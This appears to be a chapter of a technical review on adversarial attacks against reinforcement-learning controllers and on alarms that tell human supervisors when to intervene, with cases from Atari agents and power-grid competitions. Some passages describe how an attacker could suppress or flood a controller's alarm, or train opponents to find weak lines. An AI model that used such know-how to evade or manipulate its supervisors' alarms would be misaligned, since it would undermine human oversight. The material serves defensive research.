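Tong Li and colleagues also tried to raise the certified bound through training. On standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, controllers trained to avoid risk generally had higher bounds than those trained to maximize average return, especially when the attacker's budget was large. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again, because the controllers had lower returns even without an attack.

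### Values for the actions not taken

Defences like those described at the start of this section try to keep the controller's preferred action ranked first. In *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2026) examines how these defences affect the Q values of the other actions. A counterfactual here is an action the controller could have taken but didn't.

The test replaces the preferred action in a random share of states with the action that has either the second-highest or the lowest Q value. It records the drop in score on the same scale as the earlier impact measure, where 1 means the lowest possible score, and averages the drop over all shares from zero to 100% of states. If the ranking by Q value is right, the second-ranked action should lower the score less than the last-ranked one.

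| Game | Robust, second-ranked | Robust, last-ranked | Ordinary, second-ranked | Ordinary, last-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.449 | 0.311 | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| Road Runner | 0.414 | 0.345 | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.311 |

In all three games, the robust controllers lost more when taking the action they ranked second than when taking the one they ranked last. The ordinary controllers lost more with the action they ranked last, though in Freeway the difference is within the margin of error. Korkmaz also tested RADIAL and the method from Li's 2024 paper, and reports the same pattern of losses relative to ordinary controllers. The robust controllers also had higher Q values than the ordinary ones but scored about the same, so at least some of the robust controllers' Q values must be too high.

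Q values assume one unusual action followed by normal play, so when the test replaces half of all actions, it also measures how well a controller copes with repeated mistakes. This weakens the comparison between robust and ordinary controllers, but the reversed order within the same robust controller is harder to explain this way. The consistent reversal in the table conflicts with Korkmaz's claim that robust training gives the unchosen actions random values, because random values would make the two replacements about equally harmful.

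A small example from the paper suggests how a reversal could arise. Three actions have true values of 1, 0.30 and 0.28. The penalty depends on the strongest rival to the best action, so training can reduce it by raising the first value and lowering the second. If the values become 1.05, 0.285 and 0.294, the first action has a larger lead, but the other two have swapped places. With the other constants at plausible settings (a gamma of 0.9 and an attack size of 0.1), the penalty falls by about 0.1 while the ordinary training error rises from 0 to only about 0.0015, so training favors the distorted values.

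The proof uses a penalty that keeps falling as the lead grows. One of the penalties from Zhang's group is instead a hinge loss, which stops falling once the lead is large enough, so the distortion needn't continue without limit. Korkmaz's other theorem, on a trade-off between accurate values and robustness, shows that correct Q values can be fragile and inflated ones robust. In the proof's example, though, lowering the rival action's value would give the same protection without overestimating anything.

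These findings are consistent with the result that the best policy can also be robust, because in Korkmaz's examples the right action still ranks highest and only the values of the lower-ranked actions are distorted. The paper also makes the broader claim that ordinary training matches human decision-making and robust training destroys this match. That claim is based on an analogy with brain-imaging studies, and the experiments involved no people.

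Korkmaz doesn't discuss explanations for operators, but the finding seems to make some of them less reliable than others. An altered screen that makes the controller change its action can still be checked on the controller itself. An explanation that compares values, such as "braking is worth 0.8 and coasting −6.7", relies on numbers that robust training may distort. A supervisor who asks for the second-best action could get one that does more harm than the one ranked worst. The finding also strengthens the earlier doubt about using the gap between the best and worst Q values to pick out important moments. Whether the Beamrider agent has the same problem is unknown, because its penalty acts on gradients and doesn't reward a larger lead, but Korkmaz's replacement test could check this directly.

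## Safety margins in Pong and Beamrider

Robust training makes controllers harder to mislead, but they will still sometimes be wrong, and a person supervising several can't watch every decision. The Beamrider decision tool displays a safety margin beside its altered screens so that the operator knows when to look. Grushin, Woods and colleagues introduced the measure in a two-page paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The same four researchers published the full method in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

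### What a few random actions would cost

In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. When the ball is about to arrive, one wrong move can lose the point. Grushin and colleagues measure this difference by replacing the controller's actions with random ones and recording how much return it loses. The true criticality at time t is

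c(t, n) = E[return if the policy acts throughout] − E[return if the next n actions are random]

where E is an average over chance events, and the policy takes over again after the n random actions.

In the three-step driving example, braking is worth about 0.8 and coasting about −6.7. A random choice between them is worth −2.95 on average, so for a car that would have braked, the true criticality of one action is 0.8 − (−2.95), or 3.75.

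The random choice can also be the action the policy would have taken. With nine actions, this happens one time in nine, so n random actions usually include slightly fewer than n mistakes.

Other researchers had used the variance of the return as a measure of criticality. Grushin and colleagues show with an example why the average loss is better. Suppose the policy's choice among 21 actions earns 100 and each of the others earns −100. A random action then loses about 190 on average. If the 21 actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action loses only 100 on average, yet the variance is twice as high.

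Calculating the average exactly would mean trying every sequence of actions, and nine actions over 16 steps give nearly two quadrillion sequences. Grushin and colleagues estimate it in a simulator instead:

1. Play the game up to time t and save its state.
2. Let the policy continue for h steps and record the discounted reward.
3. Reload the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy play the rest of the h steps, and record the discounted reward again.
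4. Repeat step 3 with new random actions, and subtract the average result from the result of step 2.

They repeat step 3 at least ten times and stop once they are 95 per cent confident that the average is within 0.2 of the true value. If the results have a standard deviation of 1, that takes about a hundred repeats.

The number of steps h follows from the discount factor. If the expected change in reward is the same at every later step, the share of the total loss that falls after h steps is gamma to the power h. To keep this share at or below ε, h has to be at least

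h = ln ε / ln γ

rounded up. With a gamma of 0.99 and an ε of 5 per cent, this is 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, or 299 steps. The experiments used the same gamma with an ε of 1 per cent, which gives 459.

The assumption behind the formula rarely holds exactly. Missing a ball in Pong loses a point almost at once, so the real error is probably smaller than the formula gives. A delivery lorry that takes a wrong turn may lose nothing until it arrives late, so a short horizon would leave out the entire loss.

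### From a quick measure to a lookup table

These simulations are too slow to run while a controller is working, so Grushin and colleagues need a proxy criticality, a number that the network can produce immediately and that tends to rise with true criticality. For this, they adapted the action gap that Yen-Chen Lin's group had used to time attacks.

They tested it on two kinds of agent. APE-X estimates Q values, and its proxy is the highest Q value minus the lowest. A3C outputs action probabilities, and its proxy is the logarithm of the highest probability minus the logarithm of the lowest. The logarithm makes this proxy depend heavily on the probability of the least likely action. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.9 and the least likely 0.001, the proxy is 6.8. Lowering the 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the proxy to 9.1 but barely changes how the agent plays.

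The Pong agents averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21. The Beamrider agents averaged about 7,000, which Grushin and colleagues call an intermediate level of play.

The researchers ran 1,000 games for each agent and picked one moment from each game. In 500 games they picked it at random. In the other 500 they picked the moment whose proxy value was furthest from those already collected, because high proxy values are rare. For each moment they recorded the proxy value and estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions, which together form one data tuple. Collecting the data for all four agents took about a week on one desktop computer.

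Earlier tests of criticality measures looked only at moments with high values and checked that mistakes there were harmful. Such tests miss moments when the measure is low but a mistake would still be harmful, which are the dangerous ones for anyone relying on the measure as an alarm. The random half of the sample can reveal these moments.

For each number of random actions, Grushin and colleagues plotted loss against proxy value and smoothed the points into a continuous density. At each proxy value, they took the 95th percentile of loss as an upper bound, which 95 per cent of comparable moments don't exceed. They then adjusted the bound so that it never falls as the proxy value rises. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this bound and those for all smaller numbers tested stay within the loss the user will tolerate.

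The following bounds are invented to show how the lookup works:

| Random actions | 95% bound on loss, proxy value 2 | 95% bound on loss, proxy value 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

If the operator will tolerate a loss of 1, the margin at a proxy value of 2 is 4 actions, because the bound is within that limit for 1, 2 and 4 actions but not for 8. At a proxy value of 6, the margin is 1 action. If the operator will tolerate a loss of only 0.5, the margins shrink to 2 and 0 actions, respectively.

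Grushin and colleagues argue that users can easily interpret losses in units of reward, and they used tolerances of 0.5 and 1 in their experiments. But a loss of one point would be negligible for an agent that scores 7,000, so the rewards were probably rescaled for training, as is common with Atari games. This makes a tolerance harder to choose, because an operator would need to know what a loss of 1 on the rescaled rewards means in the game.

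Testing only some numbers of random actions usually makes the safety margin too small, so a margin of 4 in the table could really be 5, 6 or 7. The margin can also be too large if more random actions sometimes do less harm. This happened with the APE-X agent in Pong, where a run of random moves could disrupt the agent's play enough that it lost a second point after the run had ended. In some cases, 16 random moves were more likely to cause this second loss than 32. Grushin and colleagues recommend testing every number from 1 to 32 for such an agent.

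### How often the bound holds

To check the bounds, Grushin and colleagues rebuilt them from 800 of the 1,000 tuples, after removing the 5 per cent with the highest proxy values. They measured how often the loss in the remaining 200 stayed within the bound. The percentile error is 95 per cent minus this success rate, so a positive error means the bound failed more than 5 per cent of the time.

Across the four agents and six numbers of random actions, the error ranged from −0.05 to 0.02, so the bound held in 93 to 100 per cent of the 200 cases for each combination. With 200 cases, chance alone would typically move the result by about 1.5 percentage points, so even 93 per cent is consistent with a correct bound.

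The check is weaker at high proxy values, which matter most because alarms depend on the bound there. It averages over all proxy values, and data at the high ones are sparse. Grushin and colleagues roughly estimated that each point on the bound rests on the equivalent of 35 to 51 tuples, which could put the error as high as 0.08 to 0.10. A nominal 95 per cent might then be only 85 per cent. They warn that this estimate isn't entirely reliable.

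The lookup tables also leave out the 5 per cent of tuples with the highest proxy values, so a live controller can produce a value higher than any in the table. A cautious designer would assume a margin of 0 for such a value. The data also exclude the last 32 steps of every game.

More fundamentally, the bound applies to the average loss over many random sequences, not to the loss in any one of them. Suppose one of nine actions would destroy the ship, for a loss of 8, and the other eight would lose nothing. The average loss from a random action is 0.89, so with a tolerance of 1 the margin is at least 1, even though a single action could lose 8. The 2023 paper describes the margin as the number of random actions with only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the tolerance, but a bound on the average loss doesn't support so strong a reading.

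### Half of the deaths

In a second test, Grushin and colleagues ran 100 games of Beamrider with each agent and looked up the margin shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed. They left out Pong because its agents rarely lost a point. The table gives average margins:

| Agent and tolerance | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
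| APE-X, 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| A3C, 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

Safety margins shrank before death. For A3C, they were well below average at least four steps before death. For APE-X, they were still about average four steps before death and fell only in the last two steps.

In the same games, the proxy value just before the agent's death was among the highest 5 per cent of all values in 47 per cent of cases for the A3C agent and 22 per cent for the APE-X agent. An alarm raised at a random 5 per cent of moments would have caught about 5 per cent of deaths, so the action gap does provide information about danger. The A3C figure is the basis for the conclusion in the 2024 paper's abstract that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent about half of an agent's losses.

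That conclusion goes well beyond what was measured. The abstract describes the 5 per cent as the moments with the smallest safety margins, but the researchers ranked moments by proxy value. Ranking by margin would give the same order, except that margins take only a few values, so many moments tie for the lowest. With a tolerance of 0.5, APE-X's margin averaged below 1 over the whole game, so an operator who looked whenever it reached 0 would probably look far more than 5 per cent of the time.

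The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Atari agents usually choose an action every four frames, or about 15 times a second. If these agents did too, one step lasts about 0.07 seconds and four steps last about a quarter of a second, roughly the time a person needs to react. The ship may already be impossible to save by then. Grushin and colleagues don't report how often the proxy value was high earlier than this.

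Then the person has to choose a better action than the agent did. No person or stronger agent took over in these games, so nobody knows how many of the deaths were avoidable. The researchers list a user study as future work. They could have learned something without recruiting anyone by letting a much better Beamrider agent take over whenever the proxy value was in the top 5 per cent and counting the deaths that remained.

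False alarms also take up a person's time. Suppose a game lasts 2,000 steps and ends in one death. The top 5 per cent is then 100 steps per game, and even for A3C more than half of the games would end without an alarm at the last step. That makes over 200 flagged steps for every death that the alarm catches. Each step lasts a fifteenth of a second, which is too short for a person to watch on its own, so watching 5 per cent of the decisions could take much more than 5 per cent of a person's time.

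The number of independent cases may also be smaller than 100. One step before death, APE-X's margin at a tolerance of 1 was exactly 2 in every game, and two steps before death, A3C's was exactly 4. Coarse margins could explain some of this uniformity, but Beamrider is deterministic, and many of the games may have ended in nearly the same way.

### When the policy itself is bad

True criticality compares random actions with the policy's own. If the policy is about to steer into an enemy, random actions can hardly do worse, so true criticality is low when help would be most useful.

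In the braking example, a car that correctly brakes has a true criticality of 3.75. A faulty controller that coasts in the same situation but otherwise behaves the same would earn −6.7, while a random action would earn −2.95 on average, so the controller's true criticality is −3.75. By this measure, the more dangerous car appears to lose nothing by acting at random.

Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Comparing random actions with an optimal policy would solve it, but finding an optimal policy may be intractable, and anyone who had one would use it as the controller. They argue that the proxy usually stays high in such cases. The network chose the fatal action because that action had worked in similar situations, and in most of those the choice mattered, so the network still predicts a large difference between good and bad actions. They cite the shrinking margins before death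 as evidence.

The reply is plausible, but it gives up much of what made the method attractive. By the method's own standard, an alarm before a fatal mistake becomes a useful false positive, and the 95 per cent bound doesn't measure how useful it is. The alarm also depends on the agent having met similar situations in training. In an unfamiliar situation, the gap between the agent's best and worst actions could be any size. Even in Beamrider, which was familiar, the proxy value was outside the top 5 per cent before 53 per cent of A3C's deaths and 78 per cent of APE-X's.

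### Random mistakes and deliberate ones

Grushin and colleagues decided against replacing the policy's actions with the ones it ranks worst, because a faulty policy's ranking may be wrong and the action it ranks last may do no harm. Korkmaz found that robust training can cause a policy to rank the second-best action below the worst one, which supports this choice.

Random actions are also a limited test, because they tend to cancel out. A paddle that moves up or down at random 16 times typically ends up about 4 moves from where it started, while a faulty sensor that always pushed it the same way would take it 16 moves away. A controller with a margin of 16 random actions may therefore not survive 16 steps of a persistent fault, let alone an attacker who plans ahead.

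*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) measures criticality with planned disturbances instead. It trains an adversary to make small changes to the actions of a robot policy that learned by imitation, and a network to estimate the resulting values. Those estimates give every state in the demonstrations a criticality score. Planned disturbances are closer to the worst case, but the score depends on how strong the adversary is, and if its training fails, a dangerous state would look safe.

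Tampering can also stop the alarm from going off, because the proxy value comes from the same observation that an attacker may have altered. The braking car's score is the difference between its two Q values, so the absolute value of the score is the action gap. The false readings that made the car coast towards the vehicle ahead changed the score from 2 to −0.05. This reduced the action gap to 0.05, which marks the decision as unimportant. With two actions, the smallest change that flips the decision always leaves the gap close to zero, because the two Q values are equal at the decision boundary.

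With more than two actions, the gap can stay large after an attack changes the chosen action, but an attacker who can compute gradients could lower the gap directly. Removing an approaching enemy from the screen would probably lower it too. An attacker could also raise the gap at harmless moments until the operator stops responding to alarms. Grushin and colleagues test none of this, but they ask whether attacks reduce safety margins and whether one could train the proxy to rise during an attack. A margin computed from a separate sensor would be harder to manipulate.

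### Calling for help when unsure

Most other systems request help when the controller's uncertainty about its action is high, however serious a mistake would be. *When to ASK* (2026) estimates uncertainty by running the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off. If the outputs vary too much, the controller gets advice from a language model.

The action gap and uncertainty can give opposite indications of whether a state is critical. A large gap means that the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. *CARL* (2025) reports that in language-model agents, critical states had clearly higher entropy, meaning the agent spread its probability over several actions. In robot policies, *DiVeR* (2026) found that disagreement among sampled actions correlated with criticality measured by simulation.

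These results are consistent with the Beamrider ones, because an agent can have both a high entropy and a large gap. One that gives "left" 40 per cent, "right" 38 per cent and "fire" 0.01 per cent has a high entropy and a gap of 8.3 on the logarithmic scale. But the results show that a proxy that works for one kind of agent may not work for another. Pairing proxy values with simulated losses is useful here because it can test any quick measure, including entropy.

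Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use simulated driving to show that relying on uncertainty as an alarm can both miss danger and raise false alarms. They measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. This measure triggered no warning when the car in front suddenly turned right, but it triggered a request for help on a curve that the controller could already handle.

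They replaced it with a network that learns when an expert would step in. Training pushes the network's output towards −1 for the expert's actions and towards +1 for the controller's actions when these differ too much from the expert's. It also passes these values back to earlier steps, so that a request for help can come before the mistake. After 2,000 steps with the expert, controllers trained this way completed 82 per cent of test drives, compared with 58 and 60 per cent for two uncertainty-based methods. Controllers trained without passing the values back completed 57 per cent.

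The requests in that study were a way to collect training data, and the expert was another neural network. The authors assume that the expert always behaves correctly, although it completed only 84 per cent of the drives itself.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, with results less favourable to sophisticated triggers. It tested 23 ways of deciding when a controller should hand over control to a simulated expert, in 19 simulated environments. The controllers had mastered their training tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones, where they could ask the expert for help but each request carried a penalty. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Triggers based on the controller's action probabilities did significantly better than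 a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19.

Danesh and colleagues also trained a handover policy directly on the test tasks with the expert present, which wouldn't be possible in practice. It did substantially better than the simple triggers in 10 environments, so those triggers were missing chances to improve. The comparison didn't include safety margins, but the same kind of test would show whether an alarm based on them improves the score more than random requests do.

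A controller can also be uncertain without being likely to fail. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can grasp a cup in several ways, so its sampled actions differ even though all of them work. The paper's system predicts the outcome of each sampled action, and a model that handles both images and text compares the outcomes with the user's instruction. The system then keeps a set of options that contains a correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user what they meant, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the user to take over.

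The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can undo it, but the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it can't. On this view, a controller needs measures of both uncertainty and criticality, like those the Beamrider tool displays.

### Asking only when help is likely to work

Neither measure includes how well the person would decide or the burden of interrupting them. Research on learned deferral, in which a system learns whether to decide for itself or pass the decision to an expert, includes both. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the basic rule, which is to consult the expert when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the penalty for asking. If the controller's expected loss is 3, the person's is 1 and the penalty is 0.5, the controller should ask. If the person's expected loss is also 3, it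 shouldn't, even at a critical moment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) allows for experts with limited capacity, so the penalty rises when they already have cases waiting.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with people in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. Their robot explores unknown terrain, and a supervisor can send it a waypoint when it gets stuck. They used reinforcement learning to train a network on records of 134 simulated missions. The network was rewarded for exploring new ground and for requests that led to useful help, and penalized for unnecessary requests. It also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add.

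The reward for useful help is 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the area gained in square metres. It is about 6.2 for a gain of 0.1 and 10.9 for a gain of 5, so it only weakly distinguishes slightly useful help from very useful help. The robot might also have made the same progress by itself, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments in the simulator with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

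In the main trial, 20 people each supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
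| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences between the learned requests and the fixed rule were all statistically significant, except in trust. This is much better evidence than the Beamrider figures, because people received the alerts, decided what to do and improved the result. But the fixed rule was easy to beat. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that asked for help whenever the robot's predicted progress was low and the predicted benefit of help was high. It came closer to the learned requests, with 219 square metres against 232 when the simulated supervisor was an expert. They didn't test this rule with people, and they didn't test any alarm based on uncertainty or safety margins.

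The robot also had time to wait. On average, it was exploring properly again about 11 seconds after a learned request. In that time, a Beamrider agent taking 15 actions a second would act about 165 times, and the largest margin in its lookup table is 32.

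## Power-grid operation with simulated attacks and operator alarms

Power-grid operators have far more time to respond to an alarm than a Beamrider player does. RTE, which runs the French transmission network, created a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Controllers in these competitions act on a simulated grid once every five minutes, and the organisers assume that a person needs about half an hour's warning to deal with a coming blackout. The 2020 white paper *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* describes the first edition, held in 2019 on a small test network. Late in 2020 the organisers added an opponent that disconnects power lines, and in 2021 they asked controllers to warn the operator before failing.

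### Keeping every line within its limits

Every power line can carry only a limited current. In the competitions, a line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, and its power moves to other lines. Suppose three identical lines bring 240 megawatts into a city, 80 each, and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 120 each. If nobody acts, one of those soon disconnects as well, and the last line has to carry all 240. This is a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout.

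A controller can cheaply reroute power by switching connections, for example by moving a line from one conductor to another inside a substation. It can also adjust generation, which is expensive. In the example, 40 megawatts more from a power station inside the city would bring the two remaining lines back down to 100 megawatts each.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 rules. The controller sees the whole state of the grid, including the flow on every line, and has more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from. It can simulate an action before taking it, as an operator would, but it can't see future demand or failures. It has to wait several hours before reconnecting a line that has failed, and it can't keep acting on the same equipment.

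Each test scenario lasts a week, or 2,016 steps, and ends early if any customer loses power. An immediate blackout scores −100, and matching a controller that does nothing scores 0. Completing the week scores 80, with up to 20 more for reducing operating costs. The final score is the average over 24 weeks, two from each month.

### An opponent that cuts lines

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, designed the opponent for the robustness track of the 2020 competition. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnects one of ten lines for four hours. These lines also go out of service for maintenance, so the controllers had already encountered such outages in training.

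The opponent chooses which line to cut at random, weighting each line by its current load divided by its average load, both as shares of capacity. A line that usually runs at 40 per cent and is now at 60 has a weight of 1.5, so the opponent is more likely to cut it than a line running at its usual 80 per cent, which has a weight of 1. Omnes and colleagues wanted the attacks to be dangerous but spread fairly evenly over the ten lines, so that contestants couldn't predict them.

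This is tampering with the environment, so the controller's readings remain accurate.

Contestants received the simulator with the opponent included and trained their controllers in it. The winning team, from Baidu, first cut the list of actions to 1,000. It then trained a neural network and improved its weights with an evolutionary algorithm, which added about 10 points. Huawei's team, which came second, trained a network to imitate a rule-based expert and then improved it by reinforcement learning. All the learned controllers in the top ten, including these two, simulated their best candidate actions before choosing one.

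Omnes and colleagues ran several controllers with and without the opponent:

| Controller | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first place | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Huawei, second place | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| Third place | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| Entry from an earlier competition without an opponent | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Simple rule that reconnects lines | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The earlier entry lost two thirds of its score when the opponent appeared, while Baidu's winner lost about a seventh. This fits the idea that training against the opponent made controllers more robust. However, Omnes and colleagues point out that they had only one strong controller from the earlier competition to compare. The later controllers also differed in other ways, such as Baidu's evolutionary training, and the third-place controller still lost 39 per cent of its score despite having the opponent available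 in training.

A controller can survive an attack by preparing for it or by repairing the damage afterwards. In the three-line example, preparing means never bringing in more than 200 megawatts, so that any two lines can carry the load. Operators call this the N-1 principle, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any single element.

Omnes and colleagues switched the opponent off to measure preparation alone. At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether another line would overload. They combined the ten results into a weighted sum that gives 95 per cent of the weight to the worst two. If only one of the ten losses would cause an overload, the sum drops to about 22 per cent of its maximum.

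Baidu's controller had the highest score on this measure in almost every week. The second- and third-place controllers did no better than the simple rule that reconnects lines, so their competition results probably came from repairs after each attack. Training against the opponent therefore didn't reliably teach controllers to prepare, although the N-1 principle requires preparation.

Baidu's controller made the best play of the competition during one week in December. At six in the morning, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line that supplied much of the area. Over the next four hours, as demand rose, the controller took 20 actions, some of them in combinations of three to five. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The controller then failed after another attack, which they say a person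 could most probably have handled.

No operators played these scenarios, so both comparisons rest on the organisers' judgement. The second is hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, which lists this December week as nearly impossible without measures that the competition didn't allow, such as deliberately cutting off some customers. A person might have needed those measures too. The organisers concluded that such a controller would be better as an assistant than in sole charge of a grid.

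### An opponent that learns

The 2020 opponent follows a fixed rule that does not change with how well a controller copes. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent instead, but said this would require reliable and diverse controllers to train it against. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an opponent against controllers that had already won competitions. Like the learned attackers in earlier sections, it learned to lower the controller's return, but by disconnecting lines. It could attack about a sixth of the lines, once every 50 steps.

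The table shows the average number of five-minute steps each of two controllers survived, out of a maximum of 864 (three days). KAIST's controller had won the earlier 2020 competition, which had no opponent attacking the grid. The two columns come from different grids, so they don't show which controller is stronger.

| Attack | Baidu's controller | KAIST's controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 864 | 738 |
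| Random line | 104 | 55 |
| Random line, favouring loaded ones | 155 | 44 |
| Learned attacker | 7 | 35 |

Baidu's controller lasted three days without attacks and 35 minutes against the learned attacker. It had won a competition that included attacks, but those came from an opponent that wasn't tailored to its weaknesses. The frequency of attacks explains some of the damage. Attacks came every 50 steps, nearly six times as often as in the competition. Even random attacks at that rate ended most of KAIST's runs early, so the learned attacker could do little further damage there.

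Keeping a controller secret gives it little protection from attack. Pan and colleagues trained an attacker on KAIST's controller and then used it against a different controller, which survived 98 steps instead of 451. The attacker had apparently learned which lines are critical to the grid, and those are the same for every controller.

Pan and colleagues also trained KAIST's controller further under attack. Training against attacks on random lines, which favoured loaded lines much as the competition's opponent does, gave no protection from the learned attacker. The controller survived 39 steps, compared with 46 without this training. After training against the learned attacker, it survived 333 steps under that attacker and 419 under the random attacks. It also completed all ten test scenarios without attacks.

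In the experiments with simulated robots, by contrast, controllers learned poorly from training against the strongest attacker. Pan and colleagues may have avoided that problem because they started with a trained controller and barred attacks on lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout, so the controller could still learn something from each attack. But they kept the attacker fixed while the controller trained, and they report no test with a new attacker trained against the improved controller. A real attacker could study the new controller and look for other weak lines.

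### Warning the operator before a failure

The 2021 competition added alarms. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) wanted controllers to alert the operator when they had little confidence in their actions, so that the operator would know when to take over and wouldn't have to watch constantly. The competition kept the opponent, but its attacks came at less predictable times and caused outages of two to eight hours.

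An alarm names one of three areas of the grid. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers represent the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm uses 1 unit, and the budget regains 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3. A controller with less than 1 unit left can't send an alarm, however serious the danger, so it can send at most three in a row and must then wait 16 hours before sending another.

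The best time for an alarm is 35 minutes before the blackout. The organisers reasoned that an operator needs time to study the problem, so an alarm in the last 10 minutes earns nothing. Nor does one sent more than an hour ahead, because it says too little about when the trouble will come. If the controller gets through the week, its alarm score is 100. If it fails without a valid alarm, the score is −200. For a failure with a valid alarm, the published formula is

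S = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. When several alarms are valid, the best one counts.

Suppose the blackout comes at noon and the controller sent an alarm at 11:15 for the wrong area. Then m is 45, the timing is 10 minutes off, and the formula gives 100 × 0.6 × 0.67, or about 40. But the paper's own results list a score of 56 for alarms sent 45 minutes ahead, which this formula can't produce for either area. The code of Grid2Op, the organisers' simulation software, contains an alarm reward that squares the timing term:

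S = 100 × (1 − ((35 − m) / 25)²) × F

With F at two thirds for a wrong area, the noon example scores 100 × 0.84 × 0.667 = 56. This version of the rule also reproduces every other score for a valid alarm in the paper's results, so the competition almost certainly used it.

The final score is 0.7 times the operating score plus 0.3 times the alarm score. If the controller in the example earned 30 for operation before it failed, its total for that week is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 56, or 37.8. Without a valid alarm, the total would be 21 − 60, or −39.

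### How well the alarms worked

The two best controllers, entered as Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. Xd_silly sent a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 failures, and SupremaciaChina before 4 of its 8. A controller that sent alarms at random, at the winner's rate of 0.63 a day, would send a valid alarm before only about one failure in 50.

The alarms usually pointed to the wrong area, so an operator who trusted them would usually have looked in the wrong place first. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms earned full marks for location, although guessing among three areas should get about three right.

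The controllers had sent an alarm before each of the seven missed failures. Six alarms came exactly 10 minutes before the blackout, just too late to count, and one came 75 minutes before. Late alarms often followed a sudden attack on a high-voltage line. An overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, so a controller that waits for an overload before raising an alarm may be unable to give the operator half an hour's warning. It would have to warn, while a line was still working, that the grid couldn't survive losing it.

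Neither controller relied mainly on such a forecast. Xd_silly searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an existing overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. SupremaciaChina used rules based on overloads and disconnected lines, together with a network that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be. Neither used a statistical margin like the one developed for Beamrider. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, found no papers by the winning teams, so most of what is known about their alarms comes from the organisers.

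During one week in January, the way two agents spent their attention budgets affected whether they could warn the operator shortly before failing. SupremaciaChina spent its budget early, sent its last alarm 75 minutes before failing, and then made a long series of switches with no apparent plan. Xd_silly got through the same difficulty with four actions and survived until step 1,997 of 2,016. It had saved enough of its budget to warn the operator 20 minutes before it failed.

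The controllers didn't always save their alarm budget deliberately, though. In two other weeks, both sent their last alarm close to the ideal time, but Marot and colleagues think the controllers would have sent more if they'd had any budget left, so the good timing was partly luck.

The overall alarm scores, 51.9 for Xd_silly and 31.2 for SupremaciaChina, make the warnings look better than they were, because every completed week counts as 100. Over the eight failures alone, the published scores average −34 and −77. (Adding the completed weeks back in gives 55.4 and 41.1, which doesn't match the leaderboard, so the two sets of scores may come from different runs.)

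The only penalty for a false alarm is the alarm budget it uses. At 0.63 alarms a day, Xd_silly would have sent about 83 alarms while its grids stayed up, and it gave valid warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the grid could have been in real danger before the controller found a solution. An operator would still have investigated more than a dozen alarms for each correctly predicted blackout.

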